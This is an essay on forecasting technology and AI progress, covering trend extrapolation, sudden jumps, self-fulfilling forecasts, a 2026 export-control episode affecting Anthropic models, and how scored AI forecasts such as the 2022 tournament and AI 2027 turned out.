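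One likely reason is that many small discoveries average out. Suppose improvements arrive independently and at random. If a technology averages 100 small improvements a year, the number will usually vary by about ten, so the pace of progress varies by about 10%. If it averages one large improvement a year, it has a 37% chance of getting none in a given year. Genewein and colleagues report that gains in the efficiency of AI algorithms have come largely from many incremental changes, which may help explain why the gains have been fairly steady.

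The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper distinguished trends from laws. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it, and he gave technical progress as an example of a trend that people mistake for a law. He did not deny that trends are useful in practice. His argument therefore gives forecasters who extrapolate a rate good reason to attach wide error bars to it, but it does not rule out forecasting the rate.

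### Sudden jumps

Averaging works badly when a single development is large enough to outweigh all the others. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched the history of technology for such cases to judge how likely AI is to jump suddenly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, describes the method:

1. Collect inventions that may have caused a jump, and find historical data on something they improved.
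2. At each point in the data, work out the earlier rate of progress.
3. Convert the latest gain into years of progress at that rate, and subtract the years that actually passed.
4. Judge whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out.

For example, suppose a measure stood at 600 units and was rising by two a year, and five years later it reached 800. At the earlier rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years.

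The researchers counted jumps of more than ten years as discontinuities and called those of at least 100 years large. They called a jump robust if they judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. They found 88 discontinuities in 38 trends, from 63 events. Only ten events caused a jump that was both large and robust. These include the first Egyptian pyramid, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, and nuclear weapons.

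Thirty-two percent of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. This is an upper bound for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain one. A separate post, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It assumes that a third of those would pass the stricter test, which would make the share 8%.

AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, which implies about a 2% chance of one in a given trend over a 20-year forecast. That could be too low for a modern technology, because some records cover thousands of years and most of the jumps came after 1800. The choice of trends, however, biases the estimate upward.

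Even a 2% chance of such a jump matters, because the random walk that Farmer and Lafond use for costs effectively rules it out. At the solar trend of −0.10 a year in log price, 100 years of progress would make modules about 22,000 times cheaper. If it all came in one year, it would be 67 times the typical yearly shock, which has almost no probability under a bell curve. A forecaster who thinks a jump is possible should give it a small separate probability, because widening the whole range to include it would make her forecasts for ordinary years far too vague.

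Costs may be less prone to jumps than physical performance. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight, while earlier explosives had reached only about twice its power. But *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to make an explosion. Features of products, such as the size of ships, had 4.6 discontinuities per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. The two AI measures in the study, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had none, though the image recognition data covered only two years before the supposed breakthrough.

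Some jumps happen without a sudden discovery. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before 1919, but none had the range to cross the Atlantic without stopping. When one did cross that year, the record for crossing speed rose about fourfold at once.

A jump can also be a sign that the trend itself has changed. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed pace sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. One example is superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. The highest temperature at which any of them worked rose by 0.41°C a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7°C a year after it. A forecaster who corrects only the starting value after a jump may therefore project the wrong rate of change. Grace calls the link between jumps and changes of pace a quick observation that needs checking.

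### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, a forecast about chips can affect the people who make them. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, a pace he later revised. Mollick (2006) describes how companies turned predictions based on Moore's law into production goals, which then helped keep the law accurate. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* adds that companies kept up the pace partly because they feared falling behind competitors.

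In 1992 the American industry made the plan explicit when a group drawn mostly from SEMATECH, a research consortium of chip companies, wrote a shared roadmap of the technologies that chipmakers would need over the next 15 years. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, chemicals and materials at the same time, so a supplier that is two years early has few customers, and a late one delays everyone else. With a common timetable, each company could invest expecting the others to be ready.

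The roadmap cannot explain the whole trend. According to the economist Kenneth Flamm, new generations had been arriving about every three years since the 1970s, long before the first roadmap. The National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002) reports that they came faster after 1992, whereas a purely self-fulfilling plan would have kept them three years apart. Companies may have treated the published dates as targets to beat. Either way, the regularity of chip progress is weak evidence about technologies whose makers do not coordinate like this.

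A forecast of rapid AI progress could attract investment or prompt restraint. Suppose AI ability would grow by 50% a year if nobody published a forecast, and each percentage point of forecast growth attracts enough money to add half a point to actual growth. A forecast of 50% would then be wrong, because growth would be 75%, but a forecast of 100% would come true.

Now suppose growth would be 150% without a forecast, but governments alarmed by a forecast reduce growth by half a percentage point for every point forecast. A forecast of 150% would again lead to growth of 75%, and one of 100% would again come true. In both cases the forecaster can allow for the reaction, but only if she knows how strong it will be, and nobody has measured that well for AI.

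Reactions to a forecast could plausibly make it more or less likely to come true. Companies that expect rapid progress have a reason to buy more chips, which makes rapid progress more likely. But people may also try to slow progress down. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic repeated calls in June for a global pause in AI development. If a warning of rapid progress led to a successful pause, the forecaster would score poorly because people had acted on the warning.

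### Decisions by a few people

Thousands of companies and millions of households decide how many solar panels to buy, so their whims largely cancel out. Some technologies depend on far fewer people. Grace thinks one businessman, Cyrus Field, may have brought fast transatlantic communication forward by years. He seems to have led all five attempts to lay a telegraph cable, and he kept raising money after most people had lost enthusiasm.

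A few companies develop the most capable AI models, and one government can restrict most of them. On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit new models for safety testing before release. The order explicitly barred compulsory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

Ten days later the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the company's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and argued that other public models could find the same minor software flaws.

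On 26 June the US government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the government withdrew the export controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

Nobody could have predicted those 19 days from trends in AI scores. Past policy was little help either, because the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model, as Lawfare notes. Officials had worried about Mythos's hacking abilities since April, and earlier in the year the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. A forecaster might have seen from this that some kind of intervention was possible, but she could hardly have predicted which models it would affect or when.

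Because of this episode, a forecast of what a European company could buy on 20 June would have failed. A forecast of what the best AI could do would have been unaffected, because the models still existed and, as Chatham House points out, blocking a release does not slow development at the frontier. The longer-term effects are harder to judge. If foreign customers decide that American AI is unreliable, developers may have less money for the next generation of models.

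### "If investment continues"

Forecasters usually deal with such events by making the forecast conditional, so that it states that if one thing happens, another will follow. Popper thought most scientific predictions were of this kind. Astronomers can predict eclipses without an "if" because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, but neither is true of society.

Genewein and colleagues forecast that effective compute would grow about 10 billion-fold if the past decade's trends lasted another ten years. They explicitly leave out legal and regulatory limits, so the forecast doesn't cover an order like the one in June.

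A conditional forecast omits the probability of its condition, which a planner usually needs. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI will pass some milestone by 2030 if investment keeps growing, and a 20% chance if it does not. The overall chance is

0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)

where p is the probability that investment keeps growing. It is 74% if p is 90%, but only 50% if p is 50%. People who agree on both conditional forecasts can therefore still disagree about what to expect. Conditions also add up. A forecast that depends on six independent conditions, each 90% likely, applies in only 53% of cases.

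The condition and the outcome may also affect each other. Investors are more likely to keep spending if AI is improving quickly, so AI might improve quickly in the futures where investment continues even if the extra money contributes little. A government that wants to know what would happen if it limited investment needs a causal estimate, which the conditional probability alone does not provide.

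Conditional forecasts are also harder to score. A forecast that assumes continued investment can't be tested if investment stops, and a vague condition lets a forecaster excuse almost any failure. The condition "if developers spend at least $500 billion on computing in 2027" is much easier to check than "if investment continues".

### Ignorance or chance?

After a surprise, researchers can ask whether anyone could have predicted it from the information available at the time. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, cut the time needed to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. To cross the Atlantic unpowered, a missile must start at several thousand miles an hour. Grace argues that someone watching rockets improve could therefore have predicted that crossing speeds would jump as soon as rockets had the range. A forecaster who looked only at past crossing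 speeds would have been surprised because she chose the wrong data.

Another test is to try a different model on the same data, though this can mislead. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they were following a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates towards infinity. The hyperbola makes the ship much less surprising, but it also implies that ships would become infinitely large in the late 1860s. In fact, by many measures, it took about 40 years for anyone to build a larger ship.

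If a new method predicts what older methods missed, these tests show that the earlier error came from ignorance and was avoidable. They cannot show that an error was unavoidable, because a later method might succeed even if every existing one fails. Yan and Rahal argued that the limit also depends on who has what information. An official drafting the June order could have predicted it when Anthropic's customers could not.

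Scientists have been wrong about such limits before. Rescher quotes the Nobel laureate Robert Millikan, who thought it highly improbable that there was much usable energy in the atom. Physicists took a 1957 theory to mean that superconductors could not work at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. Thirty years later, researchers found one that worked at more than 90 degrees above it. Estimates of how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather have also risen, even though the atmosphere is chaotic. In each case, the supposed limit came partly from the theories and models of the time.

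## How have forecasts of technology and AI turned out?

Hindcasts show how well a formula would have predicted past progress. Researchers who want to know how well people forecast have to score predictions published in advance. The older records are hard to grade but moderately encouraging. The AI records are easier to grade, and they show that most forecasters expected too little progress.

### Older technology forecasts

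*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared published forecasts with what later happened. Of the nine features it examined, only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Predicted dates were too late about as often as they were too early.

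Kott and Perconti (2018) had experts judge the accuracy of predictions from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. They found that the predictions were quite accurate overall, especially those about technologies that gather and process information.

*How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser's review of such exercises for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was less encouraging. Many forecasts were too vague to grade, and few came with probabilities. Most also lacked a baseline, so nobody could tell whether a correct forecast had been difficult to make. Muehlhauser concluded that past exercises provide little evidence about how well people can forecast decades ahead.

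Records of old forecasts also survive selectively. Suppose a futurist makes 100 predictions and 30 come true. If people keep quoting all 30 hits but only a fifth of the 70 misses, a later researcher will find 44 predictions, 68% of them correct. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* cites a review by the programmer Dan Luu, who found that poor predictors often advertised a few successes and rarely studied their failures. Better predictors in the review knew their subject deeply and tended to learn from past errors.

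Political forecasts have been scored more carefully. Sempere notes that in Philip Tetlock's early research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead. In a 2023 study, experts predicting slow-moving variables 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07, where 0 is perfect. A score that low doesn't necessarily show skill, because if the events happened 8% of the time, someone who answered "8%" to every question would score about the same.

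The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes predictions for the following year and later grades them. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed. This 48% hit rate means little unless we know how likely each prediction was, because it would be excellent if each had a 20% chance of coming true and poor if each had an 80% chance.

### The 2022 tournament

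From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were superforecasters and others were experts in subjects such as AI and climate. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI then achieved:

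| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about one in 500. But the same improvements in language models led to all four, so the forecasting failure is more like one surprise than four. If the four tended to happen together, the superforecasters' joint probability could have been as high as 2.3%, which is still a bad miss.

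The experts forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters did, though perhaps only because they were more optimistic about technology in general. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

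Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have beaten the "no change" rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

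The institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Sempere describes the danger of learning from such questions. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance each year. A forecaster who always says 2% gets a small Brier penalty every quiet year, while one who always says 0% gets none. If the catastrophe first comes in the fiftieth year, the forecaster who said 0% has the better record for 49 years but ends with a total penalty of 1.00, compared with 0.98 for the other.

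Superforecasters earn their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within months, where it helps to assume that things will change slowly. Sempere suggests that this habit may make their longer-term forecasts worse. Forecasts also depend on which superforecasters are asked, since his own forecasting group expected more from AI than those in the tournament did.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

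The institute has since started a monthly survey, which it describes in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025.

The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel that August. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared his own and other people's forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but were still too slow. Some of the results were:

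| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
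| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had expected more than most people on the first two questions, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. He predicted a time horizon of six hours, which still looked about right in October. He and most other forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have had a large effect on GDP or employment.

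#### The FrontierMath miss

Todd expected the best FrontierMath score to rise from 32% at the end of 2026 to 97% in 2030. If the target was the end of 2030, that is a rise of about 1.1 log-odds units a year. The best score actually rose from 40% to 94% in under nine months, about four times as fast in log-odds.

His forecast was wrong about both the level and the pace. If he had known that the score would be 40% at the end of 2025 and kept his yearly rate, he would have predicted just under 60% for September 2026. Knowing the level would therefore have removed less than half of the error.

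One reason Todd gives for his early misses is that he had not appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. In log-odds, those rises are 0.71 and 0.81, while a rise from 10% to 12%, also two percentage points, is only 0.20. Anyone who counts percentage points will therefore see almost no progress in the early years of a hard benchmark.

His other reason was that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace would last. He often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one.

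#### Which trend should forecasters extend?

The time-horizon question shows what splitting the difference does. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes at 50% success and roughly 10 minutes at 80%. The long-run trend doubled every seven months, while the recent one doubled about every four. By the end of 2026, 21 months later, the two trends would give

- 10 minutes × 2^(21/7) = 80 minutes
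- 10 minutes × 2^(21/4) = 6.3 hours.

The midpoint between them on a logarithmic scale is 2.9 hours, almost exactly what most forecasters expected. Models reached three hours in April, about three months sooner than even the fast trend implied. METR's change to a new set of tasks in January may account for some of that gap.

Extending the recent trend would therefore have worked well, but extending the long-run trend would have produced a worse forecast than the panel's. Farmer and Lafond, by contrast, found that longer records gave better forecasts of technology costs. Their result depends on the drift, or average rate of change, staying roughly constant, which it did not in AI.

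Choosing an estimate between the two trends can also be reasonable. A forecaster who thinks both trends equally likely should expect her middle estimate to be wrong, and should give a range wide enough to include both. Three of the five outcomes Todd scored fell inside his ranges. His forecasts for the other two were much too low.

#### Revenue

The superforecasters predicted revenue of $90 billion by December, but it reached $100 billion with five months still to go. If revenue keeps tripling each year, it will be about $158 billion by December, and their forecast will be 43% too low.

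Todd's prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading developers may turn out to be too optimistic. If OpenAI and Anthropic account for nearly all of that, their revenue would have to grow at a sevenfold annual rate from July to December to reach it.

#### Mathematics

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Their median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids.

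Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and finding new ideas. He misjudged how AI abilities relate to one another, and perfect data on FrontierMath scores would not have corrected that mistake.

#### Company leaders

Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. He writes that someone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. A planner can easily make that correction, but 18 months is three times as long as predicted, and a proportional error in a ten-year forecast would matter a great deal.

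*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) collects public predictions about AI. By September 2026, only one of its five settled forecasts had come true, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four failed forecasts came from heads of AI companies, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site deliberately picks the most attention-getting predictions, which are probably bolder than most, and five cases are far too few to estimate anyone's accuracy.

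### Revising a forecast four times in a year

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. Its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median dates were later. They have since published scores for their forecasts and revised them.

The AI 2027 team moved its dates back in December 2025. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, as putting his prediction at "around 2030". In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The figure depended on how they combined the results. Averaging over categories gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75% or 84%. By July, they had raised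 their estimate to about 75% based on newer data.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "Automated Coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, though the forecast dates barely changed. The original model had relied on METR's time horizons, but they acknowledged that nobody knew which horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did. They added forecasts based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, and said they felt somewhat more confident.

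Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made their largest change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's median forecast had been about 2030.

#### What changed in November

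Their main new evidence was METR's report on the doubled pace at Anthropic, which attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. They took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. One way to get that figure is to take 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale:

2^0.8 = 1.74

The same calculation gives 1.2 for the low end of METR's range (1.3) and 2.4 for the high end (3), so the evidence that moved the forecast by years is very uncertain.

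Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, the AI Futures model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November. To update the forecast, the researchers kept the model and selected only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. The median date in those futures was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the dates became later.

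This is a standard way to use new evidence, but it makes the forecast depend on futures with extremely low probability in the model. If an error in the model made the speed-up's probability too low, its predictions of what happens next may also be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for such an error but reached no firm conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations, which mostly leave out further acceleration, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These make a 2027 date less dependent on the full model, although several use the same recent speed-up.

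Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also argues that forecasters should have updated their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were progressing. Naam reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from data on work inside OpenAI and Google, where AI handles much shorter tasks than the original *AI 2027* scenario predicted.

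#### Are frequent revisions a bad sign?

We should expect a good forecaster to revise her forecasts in both directions. If she knew her next revision would be to an earlier date, she should make it now. A long series of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that she is reacting too slowly to new evidence.

Sarma and colleagues report that AI forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. Between two surveys a year apart, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. But changing the wording of a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, so any single survey is weak evidence.

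Large swings are a different problem. Suppose a forecaster gives an event probability p and keeps revising until the outcome is known. If her probabilities are always well calibrated and use everything she knows, the squares of all her changes, including the last one to 0% or 100%, will on average add up to

p × (1 − p)

If a forecaster starts at 50% and updates correctly, the squared changes in her forecast add up to 0.25 on average. Suppose she moves from 50% to 30%, back to 50%, down to 30% and up to 50% again. Those moves add up to 0.16, and the final jump to 0% or 100% will add another 0.25. A single total of 0.41 could be bad luck, but if her totals were usually that high, she would be overreacting to news.

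The AI Futures Project's revisions cannot be tested this neatly, because it has changed its milestones as well as its dates. It moved its dates later and then earlier, which counts in its favour. The November change is more worrying, because Lifland moved his median by about three years in response to one external report, soon after the group had said it was more confident. Its earlier ranges were probably too narrow, at least for the speed of research inside AI companies.

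### Why did the forecasts miss?

The causes below are partly a matter of judgement, since a forecaster rarely records why she chose a number.

| Miss | Most likely cause | Would extending a trend have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Air capture and green hydrogen | Forecasters expected a breakthrough that the record did not support | Probably |
| FrontierMath | Recent trend only half believed, and scores read in percentage points | Probably, with the recent trend in log-odds |
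| Time horizons | Recent trend only half believed | Yes with the recent trend, no with the long-run one |
| Olympiad gold and the Millennium problem | Wrong idea of how abilities develop | No, there was no series of partial results to extend |
| Revenue | Demand for AI underestimated | Possibly, but the record was short |
| Faster research at Anthropic | Key evidence was private, and the model gave it little chance | No, the old trend was slower |

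The misses in the table came from poor measurement, weak theory and reluctance to believe a recent trend, sometimes in combination, and giving forecasters more computing power would not have fixed any of them. The biological anchors forecast was a failure of theory because its date, about 20 years too late according to Astral Codex Ten, depended on a poor estimate of how fast algorithms would improve.

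People could imagine the mathematical results in advance and give them a probability. The experts in the 2022 tournament gave Olympiad gold an 8.6% chance, and in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that followed. The AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed Schmidt's prediction as "pure fantasy". Schmidt's success does not prove that he had a good method, because when many people make predictions, a few will be right by luck.

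Even very short-range forecasts have missed in the same direction. Cotra writes in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her January forecast of METR's time horizon at the end of the year already looked clearly too low by early March.

### How much can these records prove?

There are few scored AI forecasts, and most cover one period of unusually fast progress. They are also strongly correlated. If five questions share the same causes and each pair has a correlation of 0.6, they contain about as much information as

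5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 1.5

independent questions. A forecaster who had simply been enthusiastic about AI since 2022 would have a good score on nearly all of them. If progress slowed next year, she would miss nearly all of the next set.

Most of the forecasts also had short horizons. Todd's scored forecasts covered periods from a few months to about a year and a half, and the tournament's covered up to three years. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their views on risks to humanity by 2100, so the scores are little help in deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust.

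The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

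## Which lessons from other forecasting fields carry over to AI?

Naik ended his 2014 study of forecasting with advice for people trying to predict AI. His rough impression was that they were insular and learned little from other fields. They usually justified this by saying that Moore's law had held for a long time, or that technology was fundamentally different from the physical world. He asked for at least some future work to examine forecasting outside computing and explain which lessons apply, which don't, and why.

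AI forecasters have borrowed a lot from geopolitical forecasting. They hold tournaments, score probabilities and recruit superforecasters, and at least one group grades its old predictions in public. They have borrowed less from research on technology costs. The best-known AI trend, in METR's time horizons, is a straight line fitted to the logarithms of past values. For costs, Farmer and Lafond got better forecasts on average by extrapolating from the latest value instead of from the fitted line.

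METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 162 to 223 days for the long-run doubling time. It calculated this by resampling tasks and attempts, so the interval doesn't account for anything that might change the pace in future. Someone extending the trend could easily mistake the interval for a forecast range, though METR doesn't present it as one.

### How AI compares with other fields

A lesson is more likely to carry over between fields that resemble each other. Some of these entries are matters of judgement:

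| Field | How often can people check forecasts? | Do they know the governing law? | How well can they measure the present state? | How many comparable cases are there? | Does the subject react to forecasts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Daily | Yes | Well | Thousands of past days | No |
| Earthquakes | Rarely, for large ones | For sizes, not timing | Poorly | Many small, few large | No |
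| Epidemics | Weekly in an outbreak | Partly | Unevenly | Many for flu, few for a new virus | Yes |
| Macroeconomy | Monthly or quarterly | No agreed law | Fairly well, with revisions | Many quarters, few crises | Yes |
| Geopolitics | Within weeks or months | No | Patchily | Few close matches | Yes |
| Technology costs | Yearly | Only rules of thumb | Fairly well | Dozens | Sometimes |
| AI | Monthly for some measures | For loss, less so for abilities | Better inside companies than outside | None in which a technology did its own research | Yes |

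Meteorologists have physics they trust and about ten million observations a day. Seismologists know roughly how much rarer large earthquakes are than small ones, but they can seldom measure the stress on a fault and don't know when it will slip. Epidemiologists have equations for how a disease spreads, but many infections go unrecorded, and frightened people change the spread by staying at home. Sempere points out a similar problem with AI forecasts. If a forecast reveals a high risk and people then reduce it, nobody can check what would have happened otherwise.

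Economists have long records for many countries, although statistical offices revise the latest figures. Sempere quotes Tetlock as saying there is no evidence that anyone can forecast economics or geopolitics ten years ahead, apart from obvious predictions and lucky hits.

Geopolitical forecasters do much better over a few months. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* compares Metaculus's professional forecasters, on mostly geopolitical questions, with someone who always answers 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. The professionals improve on that score by 0.13. In sport, prediction markets improve on it by only 0.04, partly because leagues try to keep teams evenly matched.

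Forecasting technology costs is the closest match to forecasting AI. Farmer and Lafond's cost records are yearly and often have only 15 or 20 points, and engineers have no trusted equations for how costs fall. But measurement probably influences progress more in AI. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI companies have competed to beat one another's time-horizon scores. Hundreds of billions of dollars have gone into chips and data centres in the hope of keeping those scores rising.

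Astral Codex Ten suggests that some AI questions may be far more predictable than sport, because someone who understood AI and economics well enough might know almost everything relevant to, for example, whether AI will take most jobs by 2050. That seems too optimistic, because the answer also depends on government decisions, which even a perfect theory of AI would not include.

### Do simple methods still win?

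The advice to prefer simple methods comes largely from the Makridakis competitions. In the first three, published between 1982 and 2000, simple methods did about as well as sophisticated ones. The fourth, M4, used 100,000 series from areas such as economics, industry and finance. INSEAD Knowledge reports that pure machine-learning methods did worse than standard statistical methods, and worse still than combinations of those. *The M4 Competition* reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations. The winner was a hybrid of a neural network and a traditional statistical method.

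In the next competition, which asked entrants to forecast four weeks of daily sales at Walmart, all the leading methods were pure machine learning (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*). The winners were on average more than 20% more accurate than the organisers' benchmarks.

The contest suited methods that can learn from large amounts of data. Walmart supplied data on 3,049 products in ten stores over more than five years, or up to 58 million daily figures. Sales of different products were closely related, so a single model could learn from many of them, and essentially all of the top 50 methods did this. Teams also had data on prices, promotions and holidays, and adding some of it to one standard statistical method made that method 13% more accurate.

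Someone forecasting the best AI models has far less data. METR's January 2026 update covered 14 models. The Walmart forecasters also predicted a period only about a seventieth as long as the one their data covered. Someone using six years of AI data to forecast three years ahead is predicting a period half as long as the one the data covers.

Simple trends therefore remain a sensible choice for forecasting the leading models. Other areas of AI have data more like Walmart's. Researchers have records of how scores change during the training of many open models, and a neural network trained on these records has already predicted scores more accurately than a standard formula.

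The Walmart contest also suggests that AI forecasters will probably do better on an average of many tasks than on any one of them. A smoothing method that allowed for seasons beat an older method that did not by 53% on Walmart's total sales, but by only 1% on single products in single stores. Individual products sell so irregularly that a better method helps little.

Gains over a simple method can also look smaller than they are. Astral Codex Ten discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets had only 3% less error than a simple statistical model of sports results, but that improvement was half as large as the gain from knowing how good the two teams were.

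### Base rates when the trend is exponential

Good geopolitical forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. This works well when most questions are about rare events. The easiest questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, have almost certain answers.

For an exponential trend, the result depends on what the forecaster counts. Suppose the best AI time horizon is one hour today and has doubled every seven months for six years. The forecaster has seven yearly measurements and wants to know whether the horizon will reach eight hours within two years.

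If she counts levels, she finds that it has never happened. A standard rule for such cases, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives 1/9 for the first year. Over two years the chance is

1 − (8/9 × 9/10) = 20%

If the forecaster uses growth rates instead, she finds that the horizon usually rises almost 11-fold in two years, so it will more likely than not pass eight hours. Both methods use the same seven numbers, but the first treats a steadily rising quantity as a series of unrelated events.

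A forecaster who assumes that growth will continue must still choose which period to measure it over. METR's doubling time is 196 days if the record starts in 2019, 131 days if it starts in 2023 and 89 days if it starts in 2024. Extended for three years, these trends give increases of about 48-fold, 330-fold and 5,100-fold. AI Impacts found that 15 of the 38 trends it studied changed pace sharply at some point. She could use that as a base rate and widen her range, but it wouldn't help her choose which trend to extend.

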